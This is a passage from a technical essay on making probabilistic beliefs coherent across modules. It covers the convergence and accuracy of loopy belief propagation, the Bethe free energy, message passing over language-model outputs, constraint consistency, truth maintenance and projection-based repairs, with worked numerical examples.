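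They also give an easy test for convergence. For each factor linking two nodes, the gap is the difference between the logarithms of its largest and smallest weights. The messages converge if the gaps for the links at every node add up to less than 2. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 the gap is about 1.39, so the two links at each village in the triangle add up to 2.77. The triangle fails the test even though its messages converge.

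### The contraction argument

Ihler, Fisher and Willsky (in *Loopy Belief Propagation*, 2005) and Mooij and Kappen found better tests for convergence by measuring how fast errors shrink. If a round of updates always reduces the distance between any two sets of messages on the same network by at least some fixed proportion, the update is a contraction. Stefan Banach proved that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that repeated rounds converge to it from any start.

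For yes-or-no variables the calculation is short. If yes is coded as +1 and no as −1, the factor between neighbours can be written as exp(*J xᵢxⱼ*). The coupling *J* is positive if the factor favours agreement and negative if it favours disagreement. If the weights on agreement and disagreement are rescaled to sum to one, and *w* is the weight on agreement, then tanh *J* = 2*w* − 1. For the villages, *w* is 0.8, so tanh *J* is 0.6.

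Now write each message as half the logarithm of its odds, ν. The messages then add instead of multiplying, and the update becomes

tanh ν(*i*→*j*) = tanh *J* · tanh *h*, where *h* = θᵢ + Σ over *k* ≠ *j* of ν(*k*→*i*)

and θᵢ is node *i*'s own evidence in the same units. The outgoing message changes with *h* at the rate

tanh *J* · (1 − tanh² *h*) / (1 − tanh² *J* · tanh² *h*).

The fraction is never more than 1, because its denominator is at least as large as its numerator. So an error in one incoming message produces an error at most tanh *J* times as large in the outgoing one. If every node has *d* neighbours, the exclusion rule leaves *d* − 1 incoming messages. When each of them is off by at most ε, the outgoing message is off by at most (*d* − 1) · tanh *J* · ε. The errors shrink in every round if

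(*d* − 1) · tanh *J* < 1.

For a negative coupling, one uses its absolute value. The table gives the condition in terms of the weight on agreement.

| Neighbours per node | Agreement weight must be below |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.625 |
| 11 | 0.55 |

In a group of twelve nodes that are all linked to each other, the condition allows only very weak links. The exclusion rule prevents a node's evidence from coming straight back to it. It also helps messages converge, because without the rule the condition would be stricter, with *d* in place of *d* − 1.

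Ihler and colleagues tested their conditions on three small networks. On all three, the limit the conditions gave matched, to two decimal places, the weight at which the messages actually stop having a single stable fixed point. That weight was 0.67 for a symmetric network with four neighbours per node. It was 0.79 and 0.88 for the other two networks, which were less regular and matched only under a refined condition that follows errors along particular paths. Tatikonda and Jordan's test was satisfied only up to a weight of 0.62 on all three.

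### Beyond the condition

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so messages may also converge in networks that don't meet them. Shi, Schonfeld and Tuninetti noted in *Message Error Analysis of Loopy Belief Propagation for the Sum-Product Algorithm* (2010) that nobody had found a general necessary condition.

Mooij and Kappen's sharper version tracks how errors compound over many rounds instead of bounding each round by its worst node. It guarantees that messages converge on every tree, however strong the couplings. They refined it by including each node's own evidence, since a node with strong evidence responds less to its neighbours. They tested the refined condition on random networks in which every variable was linked to every other. It guaranteed convergence for 19,599 of 50,000 networks with four variables, but only 1,640 of 50,000 with eight.

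Suppose four villages are each linked to the other three with an agreement weight of 0.8. Then (*d* − 1) · tanh *J* is 1.2, so the condition fails. Nobody has phoned, so by symmetry every village has an exact outage probability of 0.5. Messages that start at exactly 0.5 stay there. But if they all start slightly tilted towards an outage, the tilt grows each round until every village's estimated outage probability is 0.947. If they all start slightly tilted the other way, the estimate is 0.053. The messages converge in each case, but the result depends on where they started.

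If four cafés all compete with one another, the beliefs can oscillate instead of settling. Suppose the weight is 0.2 if two cafés share the same fate and 0.8 if they don't. If the messages all start with the same slight lean and every node updates at once, the beliefs approach a cycle in which every café is at 0.947 in one round and 0.053 in the next. When a café's rivals seem likely to survive, the café seems likely to close, so simultaneous updates flip all the beliefs together. Mooij and Kappen describe the same contrast for a fully linked network of four variables. Beyond the threshold, attractive couplings can produce several fixed points, while repulsive couplings stop parallel updates from converging.

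Ihler and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for networks that fail the condition. All the fixed points lie within a computable distance of one another, and the beliefs end up within that distance of each fixed point even if the messages never converge. Their method also bounds the effect of rounding, which matters if modules output rounded weights. In one of their examples, rounding a weight to 0.65 could change the beliefs by a factor of up to about 1.43. Keeping a third decimal place lowered that limit to 1.04. Actual errors are often much smaller than these worst-case bounds.

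### Single loops and other special cases

A network that is a single loop has *d* = 2, so the condition becomes tanh *J* < 1, which is true for every finite coupling. More generally, messages on a single loop always converge to a unique fixed point if all the weights are positive. Yair Weiss proved this first, and Ihler and colleagues also obtain it.

Convergence can still be very slow. Mooij and Kappen consider a ring of *N* yes-or-no variables in which every link but one demands strict equality. The remaining link has weight 1 for agreement and ε for disagreement, and each round multiplies errors by about

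((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))^(1/*N*).

With ten variables and ε = 0.01, halving an error takes about 350 rounds. If ε is zero, the messages travel round the ring forever without changing, unless they started at 0.5.

*On the Convergence of Belief Propagation for Multipath Data Association* (2026) proves convergence for a target-tracking problem in which a system must decide which object each signal came from, when signals can arrive by several routes. The messages reach a unique fixed point from any positive starting values. *Extended Neighborhood Message Passing for Inference in Loopy Factor Graphs* (2026) instead changes the algorithm so that whole neighbourhoods exchange messages in a pattern that never feeds back into itself. The updates therefore stop after at most as many rounds as there are variables.

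### The experiment of Murphy, Weiss and Jordan

The success of turbo codes raised the question of whether loopy belief propagation worked only for decoding. In *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (1999), Murphy, Weiss and Jordan tested it on four other kinds of network, all with many loops. They updated every node at once and counted a run as converged when no belief changed by more than 0.0001 between rounds. They also computed the exact marginals for comparison.

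| Network | Contents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PYRAMID | Layers of variables, as in image analysis, with random probabilities | Always converged, in 10.2 rounds on average |
| toyQMR | Small random networks of diseases and symptoms | Always converged, in 8.65 rounds on average |
| ALARM | A network that medical experts built for monitoring intensive-care patients | Always converged, in 14.55 rounds on average |
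| QMR-DT | A medical network with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings | Oscillated in all four cases tested |

On the first three networks, the beliefs were close to the exact marginals. On QMR-DT, nearly every belief alternated between two very different values, and the exact marginal did not always lie between them.

QMR-DT is much larger than toyQMR and has much lower prior probabilities, since most of its diseases affect about one person in a thousand. When Murphy and colleagues lowered the priors in toyQMR, it began to oscillate too. When they replaced the priors in QMR-DT with random numbers between 0 and 1, all four cases converged to accurate beliefs, so size alone had not caused the oscillation. Weak links between diseases and symptoms could also produce it.

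They suspected that unusual evidence was the real cause, because a patient with many positive findings is very unusual when every disease is rare. To check this, they gave PYRAMID evidence that was very unlikely under its own probabilities. Belief propagation still converged in 98 of 100 runs, and in all 100 with a looser threshold of 0.001. This counts against their explanation, and they left the cause open.

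They also tried to stop the oscillations. Averaging the two values gave poor results. They had more success with momentum, which replaces each message with a weighted average of its new and previous values. With a weight of 0.1 on the previous value, three of the four QMR-DT cases converged at the looser threshold, usually within 10 to 15 rounds, but some of the resulting beliefs were badly wrong. The fourth case kept oscillating. On the networks that had converged without momentum, adding it did not change the beliefs.

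Murphy and colleagues concluded that loopy belief propagation gives a surprisingly good approximation when it converges. They suggested running it for a few rounds to test whether it suits a problem, because oscillation shows up quickly. This test would detect the failure in the four cafés example but not in the four villages example, where the messages converge to 0.947 although the right answer is 0.5.

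### Damping and scheduling

Momentum is now more often called damping. If *f* is the ordinary update and μ is the weight on the old messages, the damped update is

*m*(new) = (1 − μ) · *f*(*m*) + μ · *m*.

At a fixed point the new messages equal the old ones, so *m* = (1 − μ) · *f*(*m*) + μ · *m*, which simplifies to *m* = *f*(*m*) whenever μ is less than 1. The damped and undamped updates therefore have the same fixed points. Damping affects only whether the messages reach a fixed point, and which one.

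When the cafés' beliefs are near 0.5, each undamped round multiplies a shared lean by −1.2, so the lean changes direction and grows. Damping with μ = 0.2 changes the multiplier to 0.8 × (−1.2) + 0.2 = −0.76. The lean still changes direction, but it shrinks, and the beliefs converge to 0.5. For the villages, the same damping only reduces the multiplier from 1.2 to 1.16, so the messages still drift away from the correct answer.

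The order of updates matters too. Messages can be updated one at a time, always using the latest values, instead of all at once. This again leaves the fixed points unchanged, because at a fixed point every message already satisfies its own equation. Elidan, McGraw and Koller (2006), in *Residual Belief Propagation*, proved that if the parallel update is a contraction, measured by the largest error in any message, then every sequential order reaches the same unique fixed point, provided it never stops updating any message. They also proved that updating the messages in a fixed cycle has a guaranteed speed at least as good as that of parallel updating.

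Their own method chooses the update order as it runs. It always updates the message with the largest residual, which is the amount the message would change if updated now. Messages that would barely change can wait, which leaves more updates for the unstable parts of the network. *Relaxed Scheduling for Scalable Belief Propagation* (2020) points out that this requires computing updates before deciding whether to apply them. If computing a message meant querying a language model, those extra computations could be expensive.

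Elidan and colleagues used a damping weight of 0.2 for every method they compared, so that only the order of updates differed. Their hardest real-world examples were eight networks for predicting which proteins interact, each with about 30,000 yes-or-no variables. Residual scheduling converged on seven of them, in four to seven minutes each, while the other three methods converged on none, even with ten times as long to run. The researchers conjectured that less selective schedules let contradictory signals from different parts of the network collide, while residual scheduling often spreads one signal before the opposing one has been sent.

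According to *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* (2022), some models still oscillate even with residual scheduling, and one variant adds random noise to the selected message whenever it detects an oscillation.

It is less clear whether the beliefs are accurate enough to be useful when convergence takes this much effort. Mooij and Kappen report "folklore" that a failure to converge often means the fixed points are poor approximations anyway, and the QMR-DT results with momentum support it. But Elidan and colleagues tested residual scheduling on 11 × 11 grids, which are small enough for exact calculation, and found that its beliefs were not markedly worse in the cases where ordinary sequential updating had failed to converge.

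## When loopy belief propagation settles, are its beliefs right?

Loopy belief propagation can settle on wrong beliefs. Pearl wrote in 1988 that loopy networks usually reach a stable equilibrium but that this equilibrium "is not coherent", meaning that the beliefs differ from the exact marginals. Weiss and Freeman quote him in *Correctness of belief propagation in Gaussian graphical models of arbitrary topology* (1999). The beliefs may fit no joint distribution, or they may fit one that differs from the distribution the factors define. Networks of three and four variables are enough to show both cases.

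### The Bethe free energy

The best account of where the messages settle comes from statistical physics. Give each combination of values *x* an energy *E*(*x*), minus the logarithm of the product of its factor weights, so that likely combinations have low energy. For any trial joint distribution *b*, the free energy is the average energy minus the entropy:

*F*(*b*) = Σ *b*(*x*) *E*(*x*) + Σ *b*(*x*) ln *b*(*x*) = −ln *Z* + *D*(*b*‖*p*).

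Here *Z* is the total weight of all combinations, *p* is the exact joint distribution, and *D* measures how far *b* is from *p* and is zero only when they are equal. Minimising *F* would therefore recover *p* exactly. But *b* has an entry for every combination of values, and belief propagation is meant to avoid tables of that size.

In 1935 the physicist Hans Bethe introduced an approximation for magnets that needs only small tables. In modern notation, *b*ₐ is the belief about the variables in factor *a*, *b*ᵢ is the belief about variable *i* alone, and *d*ᵢ is the number of factors that include *i*. The Bethe free energy is

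*F*(Bethe) = −Σₐ Σ *b*ₐ ln *f*ₐ + Σₐ Σ *b*ₐ ln *b*ₐ − Σᵢ (*d*ᵢ − 1) Σ *b*ᵢ ln *b*ᵢ.

The first term is the average energy, which is exact whenever the small tables are exact. The other two terms approximate the entropy. Adding up the entropies of the factors' tables counts variable *i* once for each factor that includes it, so the last term removes the *d*ᵢ − 1 extra counts. This correction is usually inexact on a network with loops, but it is exact on a tree, for the same reason that dividing by P(closing) correctly combined the legal and finance subagents' tables.

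Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss (2004), in *Constructing Free Energy Approximations and Generalized Belief Propagation Algorithms*, proved that the fixed points of belief propagation with positive beliefs are exactly the interior stationary points of the Bethe free energy, subject to the constraints that the belief tables sum to one and agree on their overlaps. At a stationary point, small changes that respect those constraints do not change the free energy to first order. The point may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle.

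The proof uses Lagrange multipliers, which act as prices for breaking a constraint. There is one for each requirement that a factor's table and a variable's belief agree. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

*b*ₐ ∝ *f*ₐ × exp(sum of the multipliers for *a*'s variables).

This is the formula belief propagation uses to compute a factor's belief, if each multiplier is the logarithm of the message from the variable to the factor. So the messages at a fixed point keep neighbouring tables in agreement.

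Once the messages settle, the tables are therefore locally consistent. Before then, they usually disagree, and an update may not lower the free energy. *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* explains that each update sets one slope to zero while everything else stays fixed, which often lowers the free energy but is not gradient descent. Yedidia and colleagues also show that if all the weights are positive, the lowest point of the Bethe free energy is a fixed point, so at least one fixed point exists.

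Loopy belief propagation may have more than one fixed point. On a tree, the Bethe free energy is convex and its only minimum is exactly −ln *Z*. *Loop Calculus for Non-Binary Alphabets using Concepts from Information Geometry* (2013) points out that on a network with loops, a fixed point need not be the lowest point. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Watanabe and Fukumizu that the Bethe free energy is never convex on a connected network with two or more independent loops.

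### Pseudomarginals and the two polytopes

A network's pseudomarginals are local tables that agree wherever they overlap. The set of all of them is the network's local polytope, a flat-sided solid that may have many dimensions. The pseudomarginals that come from a joint distribution form the marginal polytope, which is the coherent set for those tables. The two polytopes are the same on a tree, but the marginal polytope is smaller on a network with loops. Belief propagation enforces only the constraints of the local polytope.

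If each of the three cafés has a 0.5 chance of survival, we can plot any set of pseudomarginals as a point in three dimensions. Its coordinates are the probabilities, for each pair of cafés, that one survives and the other doesn't. The local polytope is then the cube of values from 0 to 1. The marginal polytope is a tetrahedron inside it, with corners at (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The subagents' point, (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), is in the cube but outside the tetrahedron.

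Loopy belief propagation settles at that point. With the subagents' tables as factors, updating messages of 0.5 returns 0.5, and each pair's belief equals its input table. Yedidia and colleagues give the same example with one variable's values swapped, and confirm that the fixed point is stable. Under the joint distribution that the factors define, each pair differs with probability 0.65, but the settled beliefs give 0.8. An orchestrator that used this method to reconcile the subagents would see immediate convergence and perfect agreement about every café, but the user would still lose at least $0.40 on the three tickets.

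### Four variables with no evidence

Beliefs that do fit a joint distribution can still be badly wrong. The beliefs about the four linked villages settled at 0.947 or 0.053, although the exact probability was 0.5. A stronger coupling makes the error larger. For example, suppose four yes-or-no variables are all linked to each other with coupling *J* = 1, which puts a weight of 0.88 on agreement, and there is no evidence about any of them. By symmetry, each variable's exact probability of yes is again 0.5.

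If all the messages start equal, they stay equal. Each node combines two incoming messages to compute an outgoing one, so the update rule that Mooij and Kappen use has fixed points where

tanh ν = tanh 1 · tanh 2ν.

One solution is ν = 0, which gives the correct 0.5. The others can be found by setting *t* = tanh ν, so that tanh 2ν = 2*t*/(1 + *t*²). Dividing the equation by *t* leaves 1 + *t*² = 2 tanh 1 = 1.523, so *t* is 0.723 or −0.723. A message with *t* = 0.723 gives yes a probability of 0.862, or odds of 6.23 to 1. Each node's belief is the product of three such messages, which gives odds of about 242 to 1, or a probability of 0.996.

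When *t* is near zero, each round multiplies it by about 1.52, so a small tilt grows. If every message starts at 0.51, the beliefs change as follows.

| Round | Message | Belief in yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.992 |
| 15 | 0.86 | 0.996 |

A starting message of 0.49 leads to 0.004 instead. Yedidia and colleagues report that this network's behaviour changes at a coupling of (ln 3)/2, or about 0.55. Below that coupling, 0.5 is the only solution with equal messages, and it is stable. Above it, 0.5 becomes unstable and the two biased fixed points appear.

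The approximate entropy is what goes wrong. Yedidia and colleagues consider beliefs in which all four variables are certain to be equal and each is yes with probability 0.5. One coin toss then decides everything, so the true entropy is ln 2. The Bethe formula adds ln 2 for each of the six pairs and subtracts 2 ln 2 for each of the four variables, which gives −2 ln 2, though no real distribution has negative entropy. With *J* = 1 the exact marginals are close to this case, and the Bethe free energy ranks them below both kinds of fixed point:

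| Beliefs | Probability of yes | Probability that two variables agree | Bethe free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased fixed point | 0.996 | 0.993 | −6.01 |
| Unbiased fixed point | 0.5 | 0.881 | −5.38 |
| Exact marginals | 0.5 | 0.994 | −4.75 |

The biased beliefs are nearly right about how often the variables agree, but they don't reflect that "all no" is as likely as "all yes". The sixteen combinations have a total weight of 816, while the biased fixed point implies a weight of e^6.01, or about 409, which is almost exactly half.

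These beliefs are also coherent, because a single joint distribution produces all of them. It puts probability 0.9855 on "all yes", 0.0138 on exactly one no (split equally among the four variables), and 0.0007 on "all no". No bookmaker could construct a Dutch book against these beliefs, so they would pass a coherence check. In the café example, by contrast, each café's 0.5 is correct but the tables for the pairs are incoherent.

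### Where the beliefs are right

On a network with a single loop, the errors follow a simple rule. Weiss, in *Correctness of Local Probability Propagation in Graphical Models with Loops*, showed that nodes can correct their beliefs using information in the messages they receive. For yes-or-no variables, suppose that once the messages are close to settling, each trip round the loop multiplies any remaining error by *r*. The exact marginal *p* and the loopy belief *b* then satisfy

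*p* − ½ = (*b* − ½) · (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*).

Because *r* is between −1 and 1, the fraction is positive, so the belief is always on the correct side of 0.5. Only the confidence is wrong, and it is nearly right when *r* is small and the messages therefore converge quickly. For the three villages on a triangular power line, *r* is about 0.059 and the fraction is 0.889. Correcting the beliefs with this fraction changes village A's from 0.950 to 0.9 and village B's from 0.855 to 0.816, which are the exact values.

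Weiss and Freeman studied Gaussian networks, in which the variables jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution. They proved that if belief propagation converges on such a network, the means are exact, however many loops there are. The variances are generally wrong. Suppose the temperatures of three adjoining rooms, measured as deviations from normal, have a joint density proportional to

exp(−½(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²) + 0.3(*xy* + *yz* + *xz*)).

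Each temperature has a true variance of 1.35, but belief propagation gives 1.25. Modules that exchanged estimates this way would produce the right temperatures but with too much confidence.

The unrolled tree, where each room appears many times, explains why. Its equations for the means match those of the original network except at the leaves, so the mean at the root is exact if the leaves' influence fades with distance. But the correct variance is the sum of the root's correlations with all the copies of its variable, and loopy belief propagation includes only the first term.

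The practical successes came mainly from decoding. Networks for error-correcting codes are sparse, and their loops are usually long. Each piece of evidence appears only once in the unrolled tree until messages have had time to go round a loop. If the links are weak, the evidence is also weak by the time it returns. With the villages' agreement weight of 0.8, each link multiplies a slight tilt by 0.6, so about 22% of the tilt remains after a loop of three links, but less than 0.004% after a loop of twenty. A decoder also needs only the more probable value of each bit, so it can tolerate overconfidence.

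For networks in general, Shi and colleagues improve a bound by Alexander Ihler on the distance between beliefs and exact marginals. Ihler's version limits the factor by which the odds can be wrong. If that factor is at most 2 for some network, a belief of 0.9 means that the exact marginal is between 0.82 and 0.95. But for the four linked variables, any valid limit is at least 242, which is so large that it barely narrows down the exact marginal.

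### Variants with guarantees

Double-loop algorithms minimise the Bethe free energy directly. An outer loop replaces the part that isn't convex with a simpler bound, an inner loop solves the simplified problem, and the two repeat. No outer step raises the free energy, so the process can't oscillate. Yedidia and colleagues describe such methods as somewhat slower than belief propagation but certain to converge. These methods don't make the answer more accurate, since they minimise the same function. On the four linked variables they would still end at 0.996 or 0.004 after a slight tilt.

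Tree-reweighted belief propagation changes the free energy by weighting each link's contribution to the entropy. The weight is the share of trees connecting all the nodes that include the link, which is 1/2 for the four linked variables and 2/3 for the café triangle. The new free energy is convex, so it has only one minimum, and it gives an upper bound on ln *Z*. For the four variables, the bound is 6.75 and the exact value is 6.70. The messages may still need damping to reach the minimum.

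| Method | Four variables: probability of yes | Four variables: two agree | Cafés: a pair differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, after a slight tilt towards yes | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.80 |
| Tree-reweighted | 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.89 |
| Exact | 0.5 | 0.994 | 0.65 |

Reweighting removes the false certainty about the four variables but makes the café beliefs worse. Their sum rises from 2.4 to 2.67, although no joint distribution allows more than 2. The minimum is unique, but it can still be outside the marginal polytope.

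Yedidia and colleagues proposed a remedy, generalized belief propagation, which sends messages between larger groups of variables. One group containing all three cafés would make their beliefs exact. But larger groups need larger tables, and the researchers left open how best to choose the groups.

### Message passing over language models

At least two recent systems run message passing on the outputs of language models. *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts* (Mehrabi, Haeri Boroujeni and Razi, 2026) applies it to multiple-choice questions. Each model answers once, giving a probability for every option. If the models disagree, "check nodes" send them messages, weighted by hand-designed rules based on, for example, a model's past accuracy in the subject or the gap between its two most probable options.

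The method uses what the researchers call asymmetric damping to protect the strongest model. They show why a plain majority vote can do harm. If one model is right 80% of the time and two weaker ones make independent errors, the vote is less accurate than the strong model alone unless the weaker ones are right at least two-thirds of the time. Their update is

log *b*ᵢ(new) = log *b*ᵢ(initial) + αᵢ · (sum of the log messages to *i*),

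where αᵢ is smaller for models with better records and higher confidence. In the simplest version, three equally confident models with accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 would have α values of 0.38, 0.77 and 0.85. Ordinary damping leaves the fixed points unchanged, but α changes them, because it permanently scales down the messages a model receives.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested the method with small models of seven or eight billion parameters on four benchmarks: MMLU (57 subjects), MMLU-Pro (a version with ten options per question), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MedMCQA (medicine). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

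| Benchmark | Best single model | Best earlier multi-agent method | Structured message passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.6 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 53.9 | 54.8 | 55.4 |
| GPQA | 33.8 | 40.5 | 43.6 |
| MedMCQA | 55.2 | 60.0 | 62.8 |

The method made three model calls per question, while the two leading multi-agent systems made 11 and 19, and the message passing took under 0.2 milliseconds. On GPQA, message passing raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 37.3% to 39.4%. The rest of the method's gain over majority voting came from using an average that gives more weight to models with better records.

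None of this tests coherence. A correct answer counts the same whether its probability was 0.4 or 0.99. All the models also answer the same question, and the final average is a valid distribution over its options whatever the messages were. The method doesn't link that distribution to the answer to any related question. And because the check nodes' rules are not factors of a joint distribution, we can't use the theorem about the Bethe free energy to interpret the settled beliefs.

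The second system does have a constraint across questions. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) describes GRAIL, an agent built for Avalon, a game in which four good players try to identify two evil ones. A neural network trained on past games estimates each player's role from the parties, votes and results so far. A language model reads the chat and judges whether suspicion of each player should rise, fall or stay the same. A factor graph combines these estimates with the rule that exactly two players are evil.

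The researchers illustrate the need for the graph with a puzzle. Two of five players are evil, and two parties, Alice with Bob and Carol with Dave, have both failed. A party fails only if it has an evil member, so each party had one and Eve must be good. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 missed this. The sample model answer in the paper gives every player a 0.5 chance of being evil, which adds up to 2.5 evil players instead of two.

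Teams of GRAIL agents won 75% of their games against four kinds of evil team, playing 20 against each. Teams using the full DeepSeek-R1 won 71%, too small a difference to show much with so few games. Against human evil players, teams with three GRAIL agents and one human won 67% of 15 games, compared with 27% for teams that used OpenAI's o4-mini instead (*p* = 0.054). GRAIL's success seems to come mostly from the graph, because it still won 75% of its games with an 8-billion-parameter model and no input from the chat.

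Even so, GRAIL's beliefs need not be coherent. It uses max-product, a variant of belief propagation that replaces the sums with maxima to find the most probable assignment of roles. A player's score compares the most probable assignment in which that player is evil with the most probable one in which the player is good. Before any evidence arrives, the two are equally probable for each of the five other players, so every score is 0.5 and the total is again 2.5. The correct probability is 0.4, because two of the five are evil. Ordinary belief propagation would give exactly 0.4, because once the game record is fixed, the two-evil rule is the only factor that links the players, and the graph is a star, which has no loops. GRAIL can still win games with scores that don't add up to two, because it approves a party only if every member is more likely to be good than evil, so its votes depend on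 whether each score is above or below 0.5.

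## Can contradictions be removed one constraint at a time?

Loopy belief propagation makes neighbouring tables agree, but it doesn't check whether one joint distribution could produce them all. Another approach is to list the logical relations among the answers as constraints, then take each broken constraint in turn and change the answers as little as possible to satisfy it. Each change rules out an option if the beliefs are yes-or-no, or adjusts the numbers if they are probabilities.

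### Arc consistency

A constraint network consists of variables, the values that each may still take, and constraints that allow some combinations of values and forbid the rest. The simplest repair deletes any value that a constraint forbids with every remaining value of the other variable. For example, if a ferry can't sail when the port is closed, and the port is certainly closed, the repair deletes "the ferry sails". A network is arc consistent when no such values remain.

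Deleting a value from one variable can force deletions from others. *Constraint Propagation* (Bessiere, 2006) describes the best-known algorithm for handling this, Mackworth's AC3, which keeps a queue of checks to make. Whenever a variable loses a value, AC3 puts its neighbours back in the queue, because the deleted value may have been the only one compatible with one of theirs. Values are only deleted, never added, so the process must stop, and the same values remain whatever the order of the checks. Loopy belief propagation is not guaranteed to stop or to give the same result for every order of updates.

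The constraints contradict one another if some variable runs out of values, but they can also do so when every variable still has values. Suppose each of the three café subagents is certain that exactly one café in its pair will survive. "A open" is compatible with "B closed", "A closed" is compatible with "B open", and the other pairs work the same way. Arc consistency therefore deletes nothing, even though the three constraints cannot all hold, because two of the three cafés must either both survive or both close. This is the problem of colouring a loop with two colours so that neighbours differ, which is impossible for any loop with an odd number of nodes.

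On a tree, arc consistency is enough if every constraint covers two variables. One can pick any remaining value at one node and work outwards, because each new node has a compatible value and no other node already chosen can conflict with it. *A Sufficient Condition for Backtrack-Free Search* (Freuder) generalised this by relating a network's shape to whether a search can finish without undoing a choice.

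### Higher levels of consistency

Path consistency catches the café contradiction by checking pairs of values against a third variable. If A is open, B must be closed, so C must be open. If A is closed, B must be open, so C must be closed. A and C must therefore be both open or both closed, but the subagent for that pair allows only combinations in which they differ, so no combination remains.

On a ring of five cafés, path consistency has to add constraints between cafés that no module considers together. Bessiere counts these extra constraints as a drawback of the method. In a system of modules, some component would also have to store and check them.

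Freuder extended the idea to *k*-consistency, which requires that any consistent choice of values for *k* − 1 variables can be extended to any further variable. A network is strongly *k*-consistent if this also holds at every lower level. Dechter (1992), in *From local to global consistency*, showed how high a level is enough. If each variable has at most *d* values and each constraint covers at most *r* variables, strong consistency at level

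*d*(*r* − 1) + 1

means that every consistent partial choice can be extended to a full solution.

For yes-or-no variables with pairwise constraints, the level is 3, called path consistency. To see why, suppose some consistent choice of values can't be extended to a new variable X. Then one of the chosen values rules out "yes" for X, and one rules out "no". Those two values alone can't be extended to X, which contradicts path consistency. An algorithm can enforce path consistency in time proportional to the cube of the number of variables.

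With three values per variable, the required level can keep rising. In the timetabling problem, two meetings can never block a third because there are three slots, so the network is always strongly 3-consistent, even when no timetable exists. Level 4 would be enough if all the constraints stayed pairwise, but enforcing it can create constraints on three meetings at once. Dechter's formula then gives level 7, which can create constraints on six meetings, and those require level 16.

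Higher levels also require much more computation. According to Bessiere, the best algorithms for level *k* take on the order of (*nd*)*ᵏ* steps for *n* variables with *d* possible values each. For thirty meetings with three slots each, this is about 66 million steps at level 4 and nearly 50 trillion at level 7. *Second-Order Consistencies* (2014) notes that designers of general-purpose solvers largely neglect path consistency and anything higher.

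The slow part of the search can be confined to the loops. *A Sufficient Condition for Backtrack-Bounded Search* (1985) gives a bound on the search that is exponential only in the size of the largest biconnected component, a part of the network that stays connected if any single node is removed. Ten triangles in a row, each sharing one corner with the next, contain 21 yes-or-no variables and have about two million combinations. But the largest component has only three variables, so a solver can work through eight combinations per triangle.

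### Distributed truth maintenance

A truth maintenance system keeps a single set of beliefs and records a justification for each, so that it can withdraw a belief when its justification no longer holds. *Multiagent truth maintenance* (Huhns and Bridgeland, 1991) gives an algorithm for doing this across several agents.

*Service-Oriented Computing* (Singh, 2018) explains the labels that such systems use. A belief is "in" if the agent has a valid justification of its own, "out" if the agent doesn't believe it, and "external" if the agent takes it from another agent that labels it "in". Suppose a dispatcher has a police notice that a bridge is closed. A customer-service agent takes this belief from the dispatcher and privately concludes that deliveries will be late. If the police withdraw the notice, the dispatcher removes the justification. The system then clears the labels that depended on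 it and works out new ones, sometimes over several rounds. The customer-service agent also drops its conclusion about deliveries, unless it has another justification for it.

Singh adds that justifications must not be circular. Otherwise the dispatcher could cite the late deliveries as evidence that the bridge was closed, and the two beliefs would support each other even after the notice was gone. A similar error occurred in loopy belief propagation when village A's phone call came back to the village around the power line.

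Huhns and Bridgeland's algorithm guarantees that each agent is internally consistent and that all agents agree on the data they share. If a consistent state exists, the algorithm either finds one or reports failure. Agreement on definite labels guarantees more than agreement on probabilities, because the agents' labels combine into a single assignment that satisfies every agent's constraints. If the café subagents had to label each café "open" or "closed", no shared labelling would satisfy all three subagents, and their failure to agree would reveal the contradiction.

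The guarantee doesn't cover contradictions between private beliefs. The dispatcher may assume the depot has ten vans while the customer-service agent assumes six, and the algorithm won't compare these assumptions unless the agents share them.

Finding a consistent state can be slow, but *Structure-Driven Algorithms for Truth Maintenance* (Dechter and Dechter, 1994) showed that on networks without loops, revising beliefs and restoring consistency takes time proportional to the size of the knowledge base.

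### The smallest change that satisfies a constraint

For probabilities, the usual repair is projection, which moves the stated numbers to the nearest point that satisfies a constraint. Most logical relations become linear equations or inequalities. If the constraint is *a* · *p* = *b*, the projection is

*p*(new) = *p* − *a* · (*a* · *p* − *b*)/‖*a*‖².

For an inequality, the same formula applies if the numbers break the constraint, and otherwise they stay where they are.

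Suppose exactly one of three finalists, Ana, Ben and Cleo, will win a prize, and separate modules give them probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The total is 1.6, so each finalist loses a third of the excess, or 0.2. (A probability that would become negative stops at zero, and the others absorb the rest of the correction. For example, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.05 become 0.65, 0.35 and 0.)

Suppose the winner must collect the prize in person, so Ana can't be more likely to win than to attend. A fourth module gives her a 0.4 chance of attending, but her chance of winning after the first repair is 0.5. The smallest change that satisfies this constraint moves both numbers to 0.45. The three chances of winning then sum to 0.95, and correcting the total violates the attendance constraint again.

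| Constraint just repaired | Ana wins | Ben wins | Cleo wins | Ana attends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Total is one | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Attendance | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.450 |
| Total is one | 0.467 | 0.317 | 0.217 | 0.450 |
| Attendance | 0.458 | 0.317 | 0.217 | 0.458 |
| Limit | 0.460 | 0.320 | 0.220 | 0.460 |

Each round leaves a sixth of the previous mismatch, so the numbers settle quickly.

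This kind of cyclic projection converges whenever the constraints are convex and some point satisfies all of them. To see why, let *y* be the projection of *x* onto a convex set, and let *z* be any point in the set. By the flat-wall argument from the proof of de Finetti's theorem, the angle at *y* between the lines to *x* and *z* is at least a right angle. It follows that

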